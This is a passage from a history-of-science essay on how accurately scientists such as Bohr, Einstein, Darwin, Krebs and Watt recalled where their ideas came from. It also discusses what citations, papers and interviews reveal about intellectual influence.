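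In hindsight, a quantum model without spectra looks like the 1913 theory with its main result missing, which may be why Bohr could not imagine having spent months on one. Heilbron and Kuhn wrote that such "tricks of memory" were typical of the people they interviewed. Others besides Bohr failed to recall work that physics had since discarded, or even thought it impossible that they had done it.

Bohr was right about other things. In *Niels Bohr* (1962), recorded by Kuhn, Rosenfeld and colleagues, he said on 31 October 1962 that after going home from Manchester he worked on a great many problems, including magnetism, and about half a year later saw from the spectra how everything fitted together. He had left Manchester in July 1912, which puts this in early 1913, close to the true date. His denial may also have been partly a judgement about which of his early work was significant.

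James Franck's answers are a more useful kind of recollection. In 1914 he and Gustav Hertz published experiments that physicists came to see as the first confirmation of Bohr's model, though the two had not mentioned Bohr. Potters quotes Franck telling Kuhn that he knew he had not heard of Bohr's paper when they wrote their article, that he read it in hospital as a soldier in 1916, and that he did not know whether he had heard of it in between. The missing citation fits this account but does not prove it. Unlike Bohr, Franck also said where his memory was uncertain.

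### Einstein and the Michelson–Morley experiment

Nineteenth-century physicists thought that light was a wave in a substance called the ether, and that the earth moved through it. In 1887, Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect this motion. They split a beam of light, sent the halves back and forth along two paths of equal length $L$ at right angles, and compared their arrival. If the earth moves through the ether at speed $v$, the trip along the direction of motion should take longer by about

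$$\frac{L}{c}\cdot\frac{v^2}{c^2},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. For the earth's speed around the sun, $v^2/c^2$ is about one part in a hundred million. Their instrument could detect so small a difference, but they found nothing close to what they expected.

Einstein's special theory of relativity, published in 1905, made the ether unnecessary, and textbooks have often presented it as his response to Michelson's experiment. *Einstein Chases a Light Beam* (2012) quotes Robert Millikan, who had worked under Michelson, as writing in 1949 that the theory began essentially as "a generalization from Michelson's experiment". Einstein himself gave varying accounts of whether the experiment had influenced him.

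| Date | Audience | What Einstein said |
|---|---|---|
| 1921 | A school in Chicago | As a student, he wondered how to detect the earth's motion through the ether, then saw that Michelson and others had already tried. |
| 1922 | Students in Kyoto | By most translations, he learned of Michelson's result as a student, and it led him to think that the earth does not move relative to the ether. |
| 1942 | Michelson's biographer | The experiment strengthened a conviction that he already held. |
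| February 1950 | Robert Shankland, a physicist | It came to his attention only after 1905. |
| October 1952 | Shankland again | He was not sure when he first heard of it, and had taken the result for granted. |
| December 1952 | A celebration of Michelson's centenary | Its influence was "rather indirect". He knew of it before 1905 through the work of the physicist Hendrik Lorentz. |
| 1954 | Francis Davenport, a historian | He did not remember whether he knew of it in 1905. It played no decisive role. |

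Some of the variation comes from people quoting Einstein selectively. They often repeat his remark in the 1942 letter that the experiment had "considerable influence" on his work, but he went on to say that he had been fairly convinced before he knew of it. Even so, his accounts from February 1950 and December 1952 of when he learned of the experiment cannot both be right.

In 1969, Gerald Holton made the first detailed study of the evidence and concluded that Michelson's experiment had played a limited and indirect part. At most, it removed doubts that Einstein may still have had, or made him less satisfied with Lorentz's theory, which needed an extra assumption to explain the result. Einstein's unprompted accounts support this. According to *From Drag to Invariance* (2025), whenever he volunteered an explanation, he named two other phenomena: the speed of light in flowing water, which Hippolyte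 Fizeau had measured, and the slight shift in the apparent positions of stars that the earth's motion causes. The 1905 paper does not name Michelson's experiment either, and mentions failed attempts to detect the earth's motion through the ether only in general terms.

Holton did not have the letters that Einstein and his fiancée, Mileva Marić, exchanged between 1898 and 1902. On 10 September 1899, at age 20, Einstein wrote to her that he had thought of a way to investigate how motion through the ether affects the speed of light in transparent bodies (Collected Papers of Albert Einstein). About eighteen days later he wrote that he had read a paper by Wilhelm Wien on the same subject. Wien's paper described 13 experiments, with two paragraphs on Michelson and Morley's.

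Van Dongen (2009), in *On the role of the Michelson-Morley experiment*, preferred Einstein's early accounts to his late ones, mainly because of these letters. In Chicago, Einstein said that he had wondered about detecting the earth's motion and then, as a student, saw that "experiments of this kind had already been made". The order of events is the same in the letters, and the plural "experiments" fits Wien's list. Van Dongen also argued that Einstein's philosophy had changed. By the 1940s Einstein was using mathematics to look for a unified theory of physics, with hardly any contact with experiment. Other research had shown that his views at the time coloured his memories of how he found general relativity.

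The Chicago talk is imperfect evidence. It survives only as a typescript of a listener's shorthand notes, and one sentence about general relativity is garbled. Einstein was also speaking in Michelson's home city, where praise for Michelson would have been welcome. But he did not need to invent a story about his own plans for an experiment to be polite, and he is unlikely to have invented one that matched letters his audience had never seen.

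The Kyoto talk adds less. Einstein spoke without preparation, presumably in German, and the only record is his interpreter's notes in Japanese. The notes to the *Kyoto Lecture* in the Collected Papers of Albert Einstein give six published translations of the crucial passage. In five, Einstein says he learned of Michelson's result as a student. In the sixth, by Ryoichi Itagaki, he says only what he would have concluded if he had known of it. Van Dongen reasonably took the Chicago talk as support for the usual reading, but if the two talks agree, that may only mean that Einstein told the same story twice in two years.

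Einstein therefore very probably knew of the experiment before 1905, contrary to what he said in 1950. It may not have influenced him, since he could have read the two paragraphs in Wien and thought little of them. Two years later, in September 1901, he told his friend Marcel Grossmann that he had found a simpler way to investigate the motion of matter relative to the ether, according to an editorial note in the Collected Papers of Albert Einstein. This does not fit well with the idea that Michelson's result quickly persuaded him that there was no such motion. Van Dongen did not return to Millikan's version, and counted the experiment as one of many influences.

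### Darwin, Malthus and "without any theory"

Charles Darwin wrote his autobiography in 1876, nearly forty years after he thought of natural selection. He recalled that he opened his first notebook on the origin of species in July 1837 and collected facts "without any theory". He soon saw that breeders produce useful races by choosing which animals and plants to breed from, but he did not see how such selection could happen in nature. Then, in October 1838, he read Thomas Malthus's essay on population "for amusement". Malthus argued that unchecked human populations double about every 25 years and so outgrow their food supply. It struck Darwin at once that, in the struggle for existence, favourable variations would tend to survive and unfavourable ones to disappear. He wrote that he had at last found a theory to work with.

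Darwin's notebooks support what he said about Malthus. In an entry dated 28 September 1838, he discussed Malthus's argument and described "a force like a hundred thousand wedges" pushing living things into the gaps in nature. He later misremembered the date by only a few days. Darwin had cut this page out of the notebook, and the 1960 edition lacked it. Until editors published the page in 1967, someone who knew only the printed text could have suspected him of exaggerating his debt to Malthus.

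Darwin already had a theory, however, and repeatedly used the phrase "my theory" in his notebooks well before he read Malthus. In the first notebook he speculated that simple living particles arise spontaneously and give rise to lines of species, and that species have natural lifespans, as individuals do. He also drew a branching tree of descent and wrote "I think" above it. He gave up the idea that species have lifespans, and by 1838 he was considering whether habits that continue over many generations could change an animal's structure. In 1980, David Kohn traced this succession of rejected theories and argued that they had helped lead Darwin to natural selection.

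Darwin's "at once" is also too simple. Howard Gruber pointed out that on the day after the Malthus entry, Darwin wrote at length about sexual curiosity in primates and gave no sign of having just solved his main problem. About two months later, he condensed the argument into three principles: offspring resemble their ancestors, small changes occur, and parents produce more young than can survive. In December he wrote that breeders make domestic races in the same way that nature makes species.

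That December entry raises a question about the order of his ideas. In his autobiography and an 1859 letter to Alfred Russel Wallace, Darwin said that he had learned the importance of selection from breeders and that Malthus then showed him how to apply it to nature. Several historians believe that the idea of selection in nature came first, from Malthus, and that Darwin saw the comparison with breeding clearly only afterwards. Michael Ruse defended Darwin's version because Darwin had been reading breeders' pamphlets about selection in the spring of 1838. The notebooks show that he read them, but it is harder to tell how much he took from them at the time.

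So Darwin remembered the right book and nearly the right date, but he was wrong to say that he had no theory before reading it. He may have meant that he no longer considered his earlier ideas a theory, which would make his mistake much like Bohr's.

### Krebs and the expensive chemical

Hans Krebs became known in 1932 for discovering how the liver makes urea, the compound in which the body disposes of surplus nitrogen. The process is a cycle in which the amino acid ornithine takes up nitrogen in several steps, releases it in urea, and becomes ornithine again, so a small amount of ornithine can help make a lot of urea. The first important clue was that liver tissue made urea exceptionally fast when it had both ornithine and ammonia.

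In 1973, Krebs recalled finding the effect of ornithine while measuring urea production under many different conditions. Five years later he recovered his assistant Kurt Henseleit's laboratory notebook from Henseleit's widow and went through it with the historian Frederic Holmes. As Holmes recounts in *Historians and Contemporary Scientific Biography*, Krebs said again that he had systematically tested all sorts of substances without a very specific idea. If the sequence of experiments had a reason, it was perhaps that he had some amino acids in stock and had to order others.

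Holmes thought the notebook did not quite fit this account. Krebs had concentrated on a few substances, mainly common amino acids, and varied the conditions. Just before the ornithine experiment, he had been moving away from amino acids and testing compounds involved in the breakdown of carbohydrates. The ornithine came from Hoffmann-La Roche, and Holmes found that it was one of the most expensive amino acids in the company's 1932 catalogue. Krebs had very little money, and there were many cheaper amino acids he had not tried.

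Holmes therefore suggested that Krebs had a reason for testing ornithine. Urea contains two nitrogen atoms, and Krebs had told him that he once briefly considered whether one might come from ammonia and the other directly from an amino acid. Ornithine has a second nitrogen atom that it might have supplied. On this view, the hypothesis led to the experiment, and Krebs forgot the hypothesis because the result was so much more interesting. Krebs read the argument, thought about it "again and again", and wrote in 1980 that he still did not remember any particular hunch.

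Krebs's statement that he tested all sorts of substances conflicts with his notebook, but the only evidence against his statement that he had no hunch is an inference from a price list. Holmes later decided that this inference was not enough to overrule Krebs, who could have come by a small sample in some way he no longer remembered, or wanted ornithine for a different reason. Holmes left the question open in his book about Krebs.

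Many historians would have preferred the document. Kragh (2009), in *Scientists' histories*, advises scepticism about scientists' own statements, but also about diaries and laboratory journals. He would accept a source when nothing contradicts it and there is no good reason to doubt it. That standard does not settle this case, because the price is a reason to doubt Krebs and the notebook does not contain his motive.

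Holmes had a similar experience with Matthew Meselson, who remembered his discovery much more vividly. In 1957, Meselson and Franklin Stahl tested how DNA copies itself. They grew bacteria on a heavy form of nitrogen, switched them to the ordinary form, and spun the DNA in a centrifuge, where strands of different density settle into separate bands. Thirty years later, Meselson told Holmes that he had mixed up the tubes in the first attempt. He recalled seeing three sharp bands on the film where there should have been two, but the middle one convinced him that the method had settled the question, and he ran shouting across the street to a party.

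The notebook had disappeared, but in 1992 Meselson found the centrifuge log and the films. The log records an experiment from 15 to 20 October, just before the first successful one, and its notation fits the design he remembered. None of the films from that experiment shows three bands, but someone, apparently Meselson, had sketched three in the margin of the log. When Holmes asked about the discrepancy, Meselson wondered whether he had dreamt the three bands. Holmes proposed that Meselson had drawn the bands he expected and later remembered the drawing as the result. Meselson later persuaded him that this explanation was wrong, but after more than three hours with the documents they still could not agree on a better one. They agreed that the films show the first signs that the experiment would work.

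### What the scientists lost and what they kept

In each of the four main cases, the doubtful or mistaken statement is a denial. Bohr denied having worked seriously on models before he knew the Balmer formula, Einstein denied having known of Michelson's experiment before 1905, Darwin denied having had a theory, and Krebs denied having had a hunch. Their positive recollections were more accurate. Bohr was right that the spectra had been decisive, and Darwin was right about Malthus. The experiments on memory suggest that this is partly because people can fail to notice or retain an influence without sensing that anything is missing.

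But historians can also refute a denial more easily than a positive recollection. One page of speculation from 1837 is enough to show that Darwin had a theory. To show that he did not get an idea from Malthus, historians would need a record that he had it before reading Malthus, and such a record may not exist even if he did have the idea earlier. Some of the difference between denials and positive recollections may therefore come from which errors historians can detect.

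Bohr and Darwin left out ideas they had since abandoned, and so did Krebs, if Holmes's guess is right. A scientist who looks back knows which ideas turned out to matter, and a discarded model or hypothesis no longer seems important. A theory that a researcher has since rejected could therefore have helped them reach a method even if their account omits it, while a theory that remains respectable is easier to remember.

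Researchers also tend to remember a long process as a single scene. Holmes observed that people remember the peak episodes but keep only a general impression of the ordinary work around them. He mentioned Darwin's recollection that he was riding in a carriage when he thought of another principle, on how species diverge. Bohr's breakthrough really was quick, though. In February he heard that spectra were relevant, and by early March he had finished his paper. Reading Malthus did move Darwin forward, even though his full argument took longer. When a researcher remembers a moment of insight, it is safer to accept that something happened then than to assume the whole idea arrived at once.

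In their report on the interviews, Kuhn and his colleagues wrote that physicists often "stuttered" when asked where a concept came from, but gave a vivid and often moving picture of the institutions and people around them. Kuhn, Rosenfeld and colleagues recorded many such descriptions from Bohr's second session in *Interview of Niels Bohr* (1962). Bohr described a nearly blind mathematician who spent a whole lecture on a calculation he could not get to work. Bohr's brother then found in an old student's notes that the same calculation had failed in an earlier run of the course.

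Scientists' memories of people and places are not necessarily more accurate than their memories of where an idea came from. A good story is easy to retell whether or not it is accurate, and the interviewers, who had prepared questions about physics, seldom pursued or checked what they heard about social life. Still, a witness can observe people and places directly, whereas she often has to infer the source of an idea.

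### Why the cases give no error rate

These cases don't show that scientists are usually wrong about where their ideas came from, because historians have much more reason to write about a recollection that conflicts with a notebook than about one that matches it. Nobody knows the real proportions, but suppose that one account in ten contained a serious error, and that historians published nine tenths of the conflicts they found but only one tenth of the agreements. Half of the published cases would then show an error.

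The cases are also unusual because they concern very famous discoveries, and the scientists had told the story of each one many times and heard others tell it. Most of the accounts date from decades after the event. The scientists also left enough papers for a historian to check, and people who keep good records may remember differently from people who do not.

The historians who checked scientists' recollections also formed different impressions of their accuracy. Heilbron and Kuhn called errors like Bohr's typical. Holmes said that much of what scientists had told him was remarkably accurate when he compared it with the records. Neither impression is based on a published count. They may differ partly because Kuhn asked people in old age how their ideas had developed, while Holmes went through particular experiments with Krebs over several years.

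Holmes's confidence fell somewhat when a colleague interviewed him about his own early career. He could not place any event in one of his years of graduate school. When the colleague suggested a plausible reason for his choice of an early research topic, he could not tell whether it was true. Someone who does not remember may therefore agree with a likely explanation that an interviewer offers. To estimate how often scientists' accounts are wrong, researchers would have to collect them before anyone looked at the records, then check every statement the records could confirm or refute, including the dull ones.

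## Reasons to credit or disown a theory

Bohr and Darwin seem to have believed their own accounts of their discoveries, and neither had much to gain from his mistake. But an author who remembers exactly where a method came from still chooses which parts of the story to tell, and may benefit from naming a theory or leaving it out.

### What an author stands to gain

The most obvious reason to credit a theory is money. If a funder has supported a theory for years, the people who work on it can cite a useful method in their next application as a return on that investment. Crediting a theory can also make a simple trick look deep. Members of a research programme may present the method as evidence that their approach works. Someone who published the theory early can use the connection to claim priority over people who found the method by trial and error. An author may also credit a theory to please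 a colleague.

An author who wants to look original has an incentive to disown a theory that inspired the method. So does a patent holder, since a rival may argue that the invention was already in someone else's work. Some fields also distrust the community that a theory comes from, so a researcher who wants such a field to accept a method may describe it in the field's own terms and never mention the community. Credit can also turn into blame, as with RLHF, which some people blame for speeding up the commercial use of AI.

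The same sentence can therefore be strong or weak evidence, depending on who says it, to whom and when. If a theory's founder writes in a grant application that the theory produced a method, a reader learns little, because the founder would probably write this whether or not it was true. An engineer who says the same thing after falling out with the theory's supporters is more convincing. A remark made before anyone knew the method would succeed is also less suspect than the same remark made ten years later, when there is credit to share.

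Likelihood ratios can quantify the difference. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the founder would make the claim with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.6 if it were false. The ratio is 1.5, which raises a 50 per cent probability that the claim is true to 60 per cent. Suppose the engineer, who finds the admission embarrassing, would make it with probability 0.2 if it were true and 0.02 if it were false. The ratio is 10, which raises 50 per cent to about 91 per cent. A statement can therefore be strong evidence even though its speaker was unlikely to make it.

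The engineer has made a statement against interest, meaning one that harms the speaker and is therefore harder to explain as self-serving. Common-law courts admit some of these statements as an exception to the rule against hearsay, reasoning that people rarely say damaging things about themselves unless they believe them. That is a reason to doubt that the speaker is lying, but it doesn't rule out bad memory. Someone who wrongly believes that a colleague supplied an idea will sincerely credit the colleague, even against their own interest.

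It can also be hard to tell whether a statement hurts or helps the researcher who makes it. A researcher who tells an academic conference that her method came from an unfashionable web forum may lose some respect there but gain some among the forum's readers, who could include a future employer or funder. Even with a single audience, giving away credit can both hurt and help her, because people admire generosity and may trust the rest of her account more if she shares a little credit.

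### Watt's condenser and Black's latent heat

The history of James Watt's steam engine shows how these interests work, because Watt and his friends Joseph Black and John Robison each described its origin more than once. In the early 1760s, Watt was an instrument maker in Glasgow, and Black taught medicine and chemistry at the university. Robison, a former student there, had recently returned from four years in the navy.

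In the steam engines of the time, which Thomas Newcomen had introduced, steam filled a cylinder under a piston and a jet of cold water condensed it. This left a partial vacuum, so atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down. The jet also cooled the cylinder, and much of the next charge of steam condensed uselessly on the cold metal. Early in 1765 Watt thought of connecting the cylinder to a second vessel, kept cold and empty of air. Steam would rush into this separate condenser and turn to water there, while the cylinder stayed hot.

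Black's theory of latent heat concerns the same change between water and steam. He held that boiling water absorbs a great deal of heat without getting hotter, and that the steam releases this heat when it condenses.

Robison made the best-known claim that Black's theory led to the condenser. He edited Black's *Lectures on the Elements of Chemistry* after Black's death, and in April 1803 he dedicated them to Watt as Black's most illustrious pupil. Robison wrote that Watt professed to owe his improvements to "the instructions and information" he had received from Black, and that Watt's powers might have "lain dormant" without Black. Black had also claimed in the lectures that his observations on vapour had benefited the public by "suggesting" the improvement to Watt.

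Watt wrote a reply in 1814, when both men were dead, and an Edinburgh journal published it in January 1820, after his own death. In *History of the origin of Mr Watt's improvements on the steam-engine*, he denied ever professing that he owed his improvements to Black, or attending Black's lectures. He was grateful for Black's conversation, and "particularly for the knowledge of the doctrine of Latent Heat", but said his improvements had not originated there. The theory had helped him calculate how much cold water an engine needed and how much steam it used. He said the improvements rested instead on the facts that steam condenses on cold bodies and that water in a vacuum boils at less than 100°F. Because of the second fact, a Newcomen engine could not produce a good vacuum unless the cylinder cooled below that temperature at every stroke.

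Watt gave the order of events in his notes on an essay by Robison, which James Patrick Muirhead reprinted in his biography, *The Life Of James Watt*. In the winter of 1763–64 Watt repaired a small model of a Newcomen engine and found that its boiler could not supply enough steam. He then experimented with a small engine of his own, and found that each stroke used several times the cylinder's volume of steam and that the engine needed a surprising amount of cold water. Thinking he had made a mistake, he passed steam from a kettle into a glass of cold water until the water was nearly boiling, and found that the water had gained only about a sixth of its weight. He mentioned this to Black, who explained latent heat to him in the summer of 1764, some months before Watt thought of the condenser.

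### What the theory could contribute

The physics supports Watt's distinction. Suppose that the cylinder has mass $M$, that warming a unit of its metal by one degree takes heat $c$, and that each jet of water cools it by $\Delta T$. The next charge of steam has to supply heat $Mc\,\Delta T$ before the cylinder is hot again. Each unit of steam gives up its latent heat $L$ as it condenses, so the amount of steam wasted per stroke is

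$$\frac{Mc\,\Delta T}{L}.$$

But the boiler had used heat $L$ to turn each unit of boiling water into steam, so the wasted heat is $Mc\,\Delta T$, and $L$ cancels. An inventor could find this loss by noticing that the cylinder got cold and measuring the steam, without having heard of latent heat. For a given cylinder, a larger latent heat even means less wasted steam.

The cold water is a different matter. It is convenient to measure $L$ in degrees, as the amount by which the same heat would warm an equal weight of water. Condensing a pound of steam at 212°F and cooling it to a temperature $T$, with water that starts at $T_0$, then takes

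$$w=\frac{L+212-T}{T-T_0}$$

pounds of water. The modern value of $L$ is about 970. If the water starts at 50°F and ends at 100°F, $w$ is about 22. If steam had no latent heat, it would be about 2. This was the discrepancy that puzzled Watt, and his kettle experiment implies nearly the right value for $L$, since warming six parts of water from 50°F to boiling takes $6\times162=972$.

The theory might still have given Watt a reason to work on the problem, because it shows how much heat goes into making steam. Boiling water away takes about six times as much heat as bringing it from 50°F to the boil. Black later recalled explaining to John Roebuck, Watt's first partner in developing the engine, how much heat and fuel steam required and why it was important not to waste it. Black may have meant something like this when he wrote that his observations had suggested the improvement. But Watt could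 have learned how much fuel steam required without Black. He listed a measurement of how much water a pound of coal would evaporate among the experiments that preceded Black's explanation.

### What the three friends had at stake

Watt patented the condenser in 1769, and in 1796–97 he and his partner Matthew Boulton were in court against Hornblower and Maberly over the patent. Robison and Black both wrote accounts to support him. Robison insisted that the main idea was Watt's alone and claimed to have known everything Watt read. Black called Watt the "sole inventor". A few years later, in a book meant to establish Black's reputation, Robison gave Black a large share of the credit.

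These statements could both be true, since someone can be the sole inventor of a machine that a friend's theory suggested. But Robison emphasised whichever part of the story suited the man he was helping. He had become Black's editor partly because another friend of Black's recommended him as likely to be "particularly anxious to support his claims to eminence". Black had never published a full account of latent heat, so his claim to it depended heavily on these lectures. Robison also admitted in the dedication that he wanted readers to know he had been a friend of both men.

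Robison's loyalty to Watt led him to contradict himself in his account for the lawsuit. He wrote that he had reason to think Watt never jealously concealed anything from him. A few pages earlier, he had described visiting Watt in 1765, when Watt pushed a small tin vessel under a table with his foot and answered questions about it drily. The vessel was the first condenser, and Robison learned about the invention from a mutual acquaintance.

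In the same account, Robison wrote that Watt was already a zealous supporter of the latent heat theory when the model engine came in for repair. This did not obviously help Watt's case and might have hurt it, because one question in the patent litigation was whether Watt had patented a machine or only a principle. The statement therefore seems to go against the interest of the side Robison was helping, which would make it better evidence than the dedication. But Robison greatly admired Watt's scientific knowledge and may have meant it as praise.

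In a note on this passage, Watt said that Robison was mistaken. He had paid no attention to the theory until his experiments led him to it, when "the fact proved a stumbling-block" that Black helped him to get over. Watt is more convincing on this point, since a zealous supporter of latent heat would not have been astonished by how much cold water it takes to condense steam. He was less definite in his notes on Robison's essay, where he wrote that Black had been teaching the theory for some time by then, and that if he himself had heard of it, he had not attended to it. Some of Maier's students said much the same about the swaying cord.

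There is also some reason to trust Watt's memory over Robison's. Watt thought that long illness and its remedies had probably weakened Robison's memory, although he was more surprised by how much Robison remembered after thirty years than by the mistakes. Watt said he would have had great difficulty recalling the details himself without notes he had made at the time or soon after.

Watt's patent had expired in 1800, so by 1814 he had no royalties to lose, but he still had a reputation to protect. Miller's *The Life and Legend of James Watt* describes him as ruthless in protecting his inventions and ideas, and determined in pursuing both money and fame. He had also described the theory's part a little differently during the lawsuit. In an account for his lawyers called "A Plain Story", he listed latent heat among other people's discoveries, and wrote that he had found the cause of the engine's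 waste by applying the knowledge on this list. His opponents were objecting to the description of the invention in his patent, so it helped him to show how much engineers already knew. The list also includes pumps, pistons and valves, and does not single out latent heat, but the account is closer to Robison's version than the 1814 letter is.

The parts of Watt's account that helped the other side deserve the most trust. He agreed that Black explained latent heat to him before he invented the condenser, and that Black helped him plan an experiment on the volume of steam. If Watt had cared only about denying a debt to Black, he could have dated the explanation later.

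Black also spoke against his own interest by giving up a share of the fame. In a letter of February 1783, more than ten years before the lawsuit, he urged Watt to assert his "sole right to the honour" of the improvements. But a generous friend might write this even if he thought he had helped, and Watt chose this letter from among Black's to quote in his defence.

Muirhead's biography includes one document from the right year, a letter Watt wrote to his friend James Lind on 29 April 1765. Watt said he could think of nothing but this machine. He had worked out how much steam the cold of the cylinder destroyed in an ordinary engine and in his own, and he compared the thickness of the two cylinders. These details suggest he was thinking about $Mc\,\Delta T$, the heat needed to warm the cylinder. The passage doesn't mention latent heat, but an excited progress report to a friend would not necessarily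 name every theory behind the work, so it supports Watt's account only modestly.

### How historians have judged the dispute

Watt's denial did not settle the question. Whewell, the Victorian historian of science, wrote that many of Watt's improvements depended on the laws governing the heat of steam, though he also thought Watt's observations had added to the evidence for latent heat. Samuel Smiles, in a biography reproduced by Grace's Guide, thought it probable that conversations with Black had prompted Watt to experiment. Anyone who knew the two were friends might have guessed this, so the remark adds little to Watt's and Robison's accounts.

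In 1952 the historian Donald Fleming agreed with Watt that the theory of latent heat had not led to the condenser. Lienhard, an engineer who cites Fleming in a short essay, goes further and says that Watt used the concept before he had seen it formalised. That is wrong by Watt's own dates, because Black had explained the theory to him months before he invented the condenser.

Miller gives science a larger role. He finds a chemistry of heat behind much of Watt's work, including the engines. Many of Watt's contemporaries thought of him as a chemist, but by 1919, the centenary of his death, that side of his work had been largely forgotten.

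Miller's view is compatible with Fleming's, since Fleming asked only about one theory and one invention. Watt denied that the condenser came from what Black had told him about latent heat, but not that years in Black's company had taught him to ask where an engine's heat went. That kind of influence is harder to notice and trace. There is good evidence that Watt knew the theory before he invented the condenser and found it useful in calculations. The evidence that the theory suggested the condenser is weak, and the evidence for Robison's claim that Watt might have achieved nothing without Black is weaker still.

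### Citations as a record of influence

Researchers now acknowledge many of their debts in reference lists, but in 1977 the sociologist Nigel Gilbert argued that authors cite earlier work largely to persuade. They have to convince readers that a result is new, important and correct, and one way is to connect it with papers those readers already respect. If he is right, a reference list is partly evidence about the intended audience, and an author who got an idea from a source that the audience doesn't respect has little reason to cite it.

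Michael and Barbara MacRoberts tried to measure how much influence goes uncited. In a 1986 study, they read 15 papers on the history of genetics, a subject they knew well, and looked for earlier work that had evidently influenced each one. They judged that the papers needed about 719 references to cite it all. The papers contained 216, or 30 per cent. The sample is small, and the result depends on the judgement of two readers, who could count only the influences that showed in the text.

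Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues studied the opposite error in 2022. They asked 9,380 corresponding authors in 15 fields about 17,154 references chosen at random from the authors' own papers. Respondents said that 54 per cent of the cited works had influenced them little or not at all. References to the most cited papers were two to three times as likely to reflect a substantial influence. The survey depends on authors knowing what influenced them, so it has the same problems as the psychological experiments. Some authors probably underestimated papers whose ideas they had absorbed, and others may have preferred to name a famous paper as an influence.

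About half of all citations may be poor evidence of what shaped the work, and much of what shaped it may never appear in the references. If the MacRobertses' figure held in general, authors would fail to cite 70 per cent of their influences. Even if authors cited only works that had influenced them, a missing citation would have a likelihood ratio of 0.7, which happens to match the rough figure from Maier's experiment. They also cite works that did not influence them, so the true ratio is closer to one and a missing citation is even weaker evidence against influence.

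A citation is more informative when the author explains what the source contributed, as Jaques and colleagues did for KL control. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes MIRI's work as more philosophical, which shows how readers were meant to see the two kinds of research, but not whether the theory had contributed any ideas to the agenda.

Ziegler and colleagues gave no reason for leaving out Taylor's quantilizers, and their silence is not evidence of a motive. They may have thought the paper irrelevant, forgotten it, or never considered it. The customs of the field can also explain why authors omit informal sources. The 2023 reviewer guide for ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, encouraged authors to cite all relevant papers but allowed that they might be excused for not knowing about work outside peer-reviewed journals and proceedings, which would include forum posts. An author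 could therefore leave out a forum post without having any opinion of the forum. Only the author's own explanation, or a draft from which someone had removed the citation, would show that an author avoided a source because of its reputation.

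## How papers, interviews and laboratories tell the story of a method

Papers, interviews and talks each have conventions about what belongs in them, so an honest researcher with no wish to promote or hide a source can still describe the origin of a method quite differently in each.

### Medawar's complaint about papers

In a radio talk, *Is the scientific paper a fraud?* (1964), the biologist and Nobel laureate Peter Medawar argued that research papers misrepresent the thinking behind them. He objected to the order of a typical biology paper (introduction, previous work, methods, results, discussion), not to the accuracy of its facts. Researchers present their results as if they had collected them with no expectations, and only in the discussion do they ask what the results might mean. This suggests that general truths emerge from unbiased observation. Medawar thought that researchers actually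 start with a guess, which determines what experiments they do and which observations they consider relevant. He wanted them to put the discussion first and admit that their hypotheses came to them "along uncharted by-ways of thought".

He offered this as a hypothesis and left the evidence to later speakers in the series. Many scientists have since agreed with him. According to Imperial College London's *How should we teach the fact that science is messy?* (2014), Susan Howitt and Anna Wilson found little to update fifty years later, because journals still mostly publish the sanitised version. People often date the talk to 1964, but the BBC (1964) listing for 4 January that year is for a second broadcast, and Ball's *Why science needs to talk about failure* dates the lecture to 1963.

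The usual reply is that a paper sets out to justify a result, and readers can judge the justification without knowing how the authors reached the result. Medawar himself gave the basis for this reply when he called discovery and proof "totally separate acts of mind". If so, a paper that gives only the proof is incomplete as history but isn't a fraud, and it misleads only those who read it as a narrative. Kragh makes the same distinction in *An Introduction to the Historiography of Science* and advises historians that publications rarely show the actual process of research.

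But the separation isn't complete. Kragh quotes a scientist who wrote in 1821 that he felt obliged to present his investigations in the order they happened, because readers can find a theory's errors more easily when they know the thinking that "led or misled its author". Some scientists of the period considered this a matter of integrity, and the custom lasted until around the middle of the century. Their argument still applies to machine learning. If researchers try twenty designs and publish the one with the best score, readers need to know about the other nineteen, because that score may be partly luck.

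### The personal voice of interviews

In a 1984 book, the sociologists Nigel Gilbert and Michael Mulkay compared what a group of biochemists wrote in papers with what they said in interviews. The biochemists disagreed about how cells make ATP, the molecule that supplies most of their energy. In their papers, they wrote as though the data had led them to their conclusions and would have led any competent researcher to the same ones. Gilbert and Mulkay called this the empiricist repertoire. In interviews, the biochemists also used a contingent repertoire, in which what people do and believe depends on hunches, friendships, training, rivalry and chance.

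One paper, for example, proposed that cells need energy to release finished ATP from an enzyme rather than to make it, and said that recent results from several laboratories suggested this. In an interview, one of its authors described a colleague who ran into a seminar, pulled him to the back of the room, and convinced him in about thirty seconds. Both accounts could be true, since those results may be what made the idea so convincing. Some of the biochemists noticed such differences themselves and tried to explain them to the interviewers.

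Gilbert and Mulkay also found that the biochemists used the two repertoires unevenly. The biochemists tended to attribute views they thought correct to the evidence, and views they thought wrong to the other person's prejudice, stubbornness or loyalty. A researcher who changes their mind about a theory may therefore also change their account of how it affected a method, even if they remember the events equally well.

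An interview doesn't necessarily give the true story behind a paper. Asking a scientist what really happened invites a story with people, luck and a turning point, and a scientist who credits only the data will seem evasive. In *Narrative stability in interview accounts*, Atkinson used two sets of interviews, about fifteen years apart, with a group that had helped find the gene for myotonic dystrophy, a muscle disease. Even a story that stays the same for that long can repeat an old mistake.

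### Pulsars and the search for a privileged version

Steve Woolgar had raised a similar problem in 1976, in a study of how astronomers described the discovery of pulsars, stars that send out radio pulses at very regular intervals. The American Institute of Physics catalogue entry *Steve Woolgar research materials on pulsars* lists interviews with 39 scientists, including Jocelyn Bell, the Cambridge research student who noticed the first signal, and Antony Hewish, her supervisor. The accounts differed on the order and timing of events. Woolgar argued that historians who combine such accounts into one story have already chosen whom to believe, and that the differences deserve study in themselves.

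Some of the disagreement may be about which event counts as the discovery. Bell saw an odd trace on her charts in the summer of 1967. In late November, a faster recording showed that it consisted of pulses about 1.3 seconds apart, and the paper appeared in February 1968. The delay before publication was less than three months if the discovery is dated to November, but about six if it is dated to the summer. The length of the delay mattered because some astronomers complained that the Cambridge group had been secretive.

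Gilbert and Mulkay went further, recommending in response to differences like these that analysts stop trying to force scientists' varied accounts into a single authoritative one. Analysts should instead study how scientists produce different versions in different settings. Their recommendation was milder in an essay for historians, whom they asked to take this up as a "supplementary goal", as Shapin noted in his reply, *Talking History*.

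Gilbert and Mulkay were right that no kind of document deserves belief simply because of its form, and that there is no reason to assume a paper is more accurate than an interview about where an idea came from, or that an interview is more candid. Some accounts are still better supported than others. Bell's charts are dated, so an account that put the first trace in November would be wrong wherever it was given. Gilbert and Mulkay also had to rank evidence, because they couldn't show that scientists' accounts vary without trusting their own transcripts as records of what the scientists had told them.

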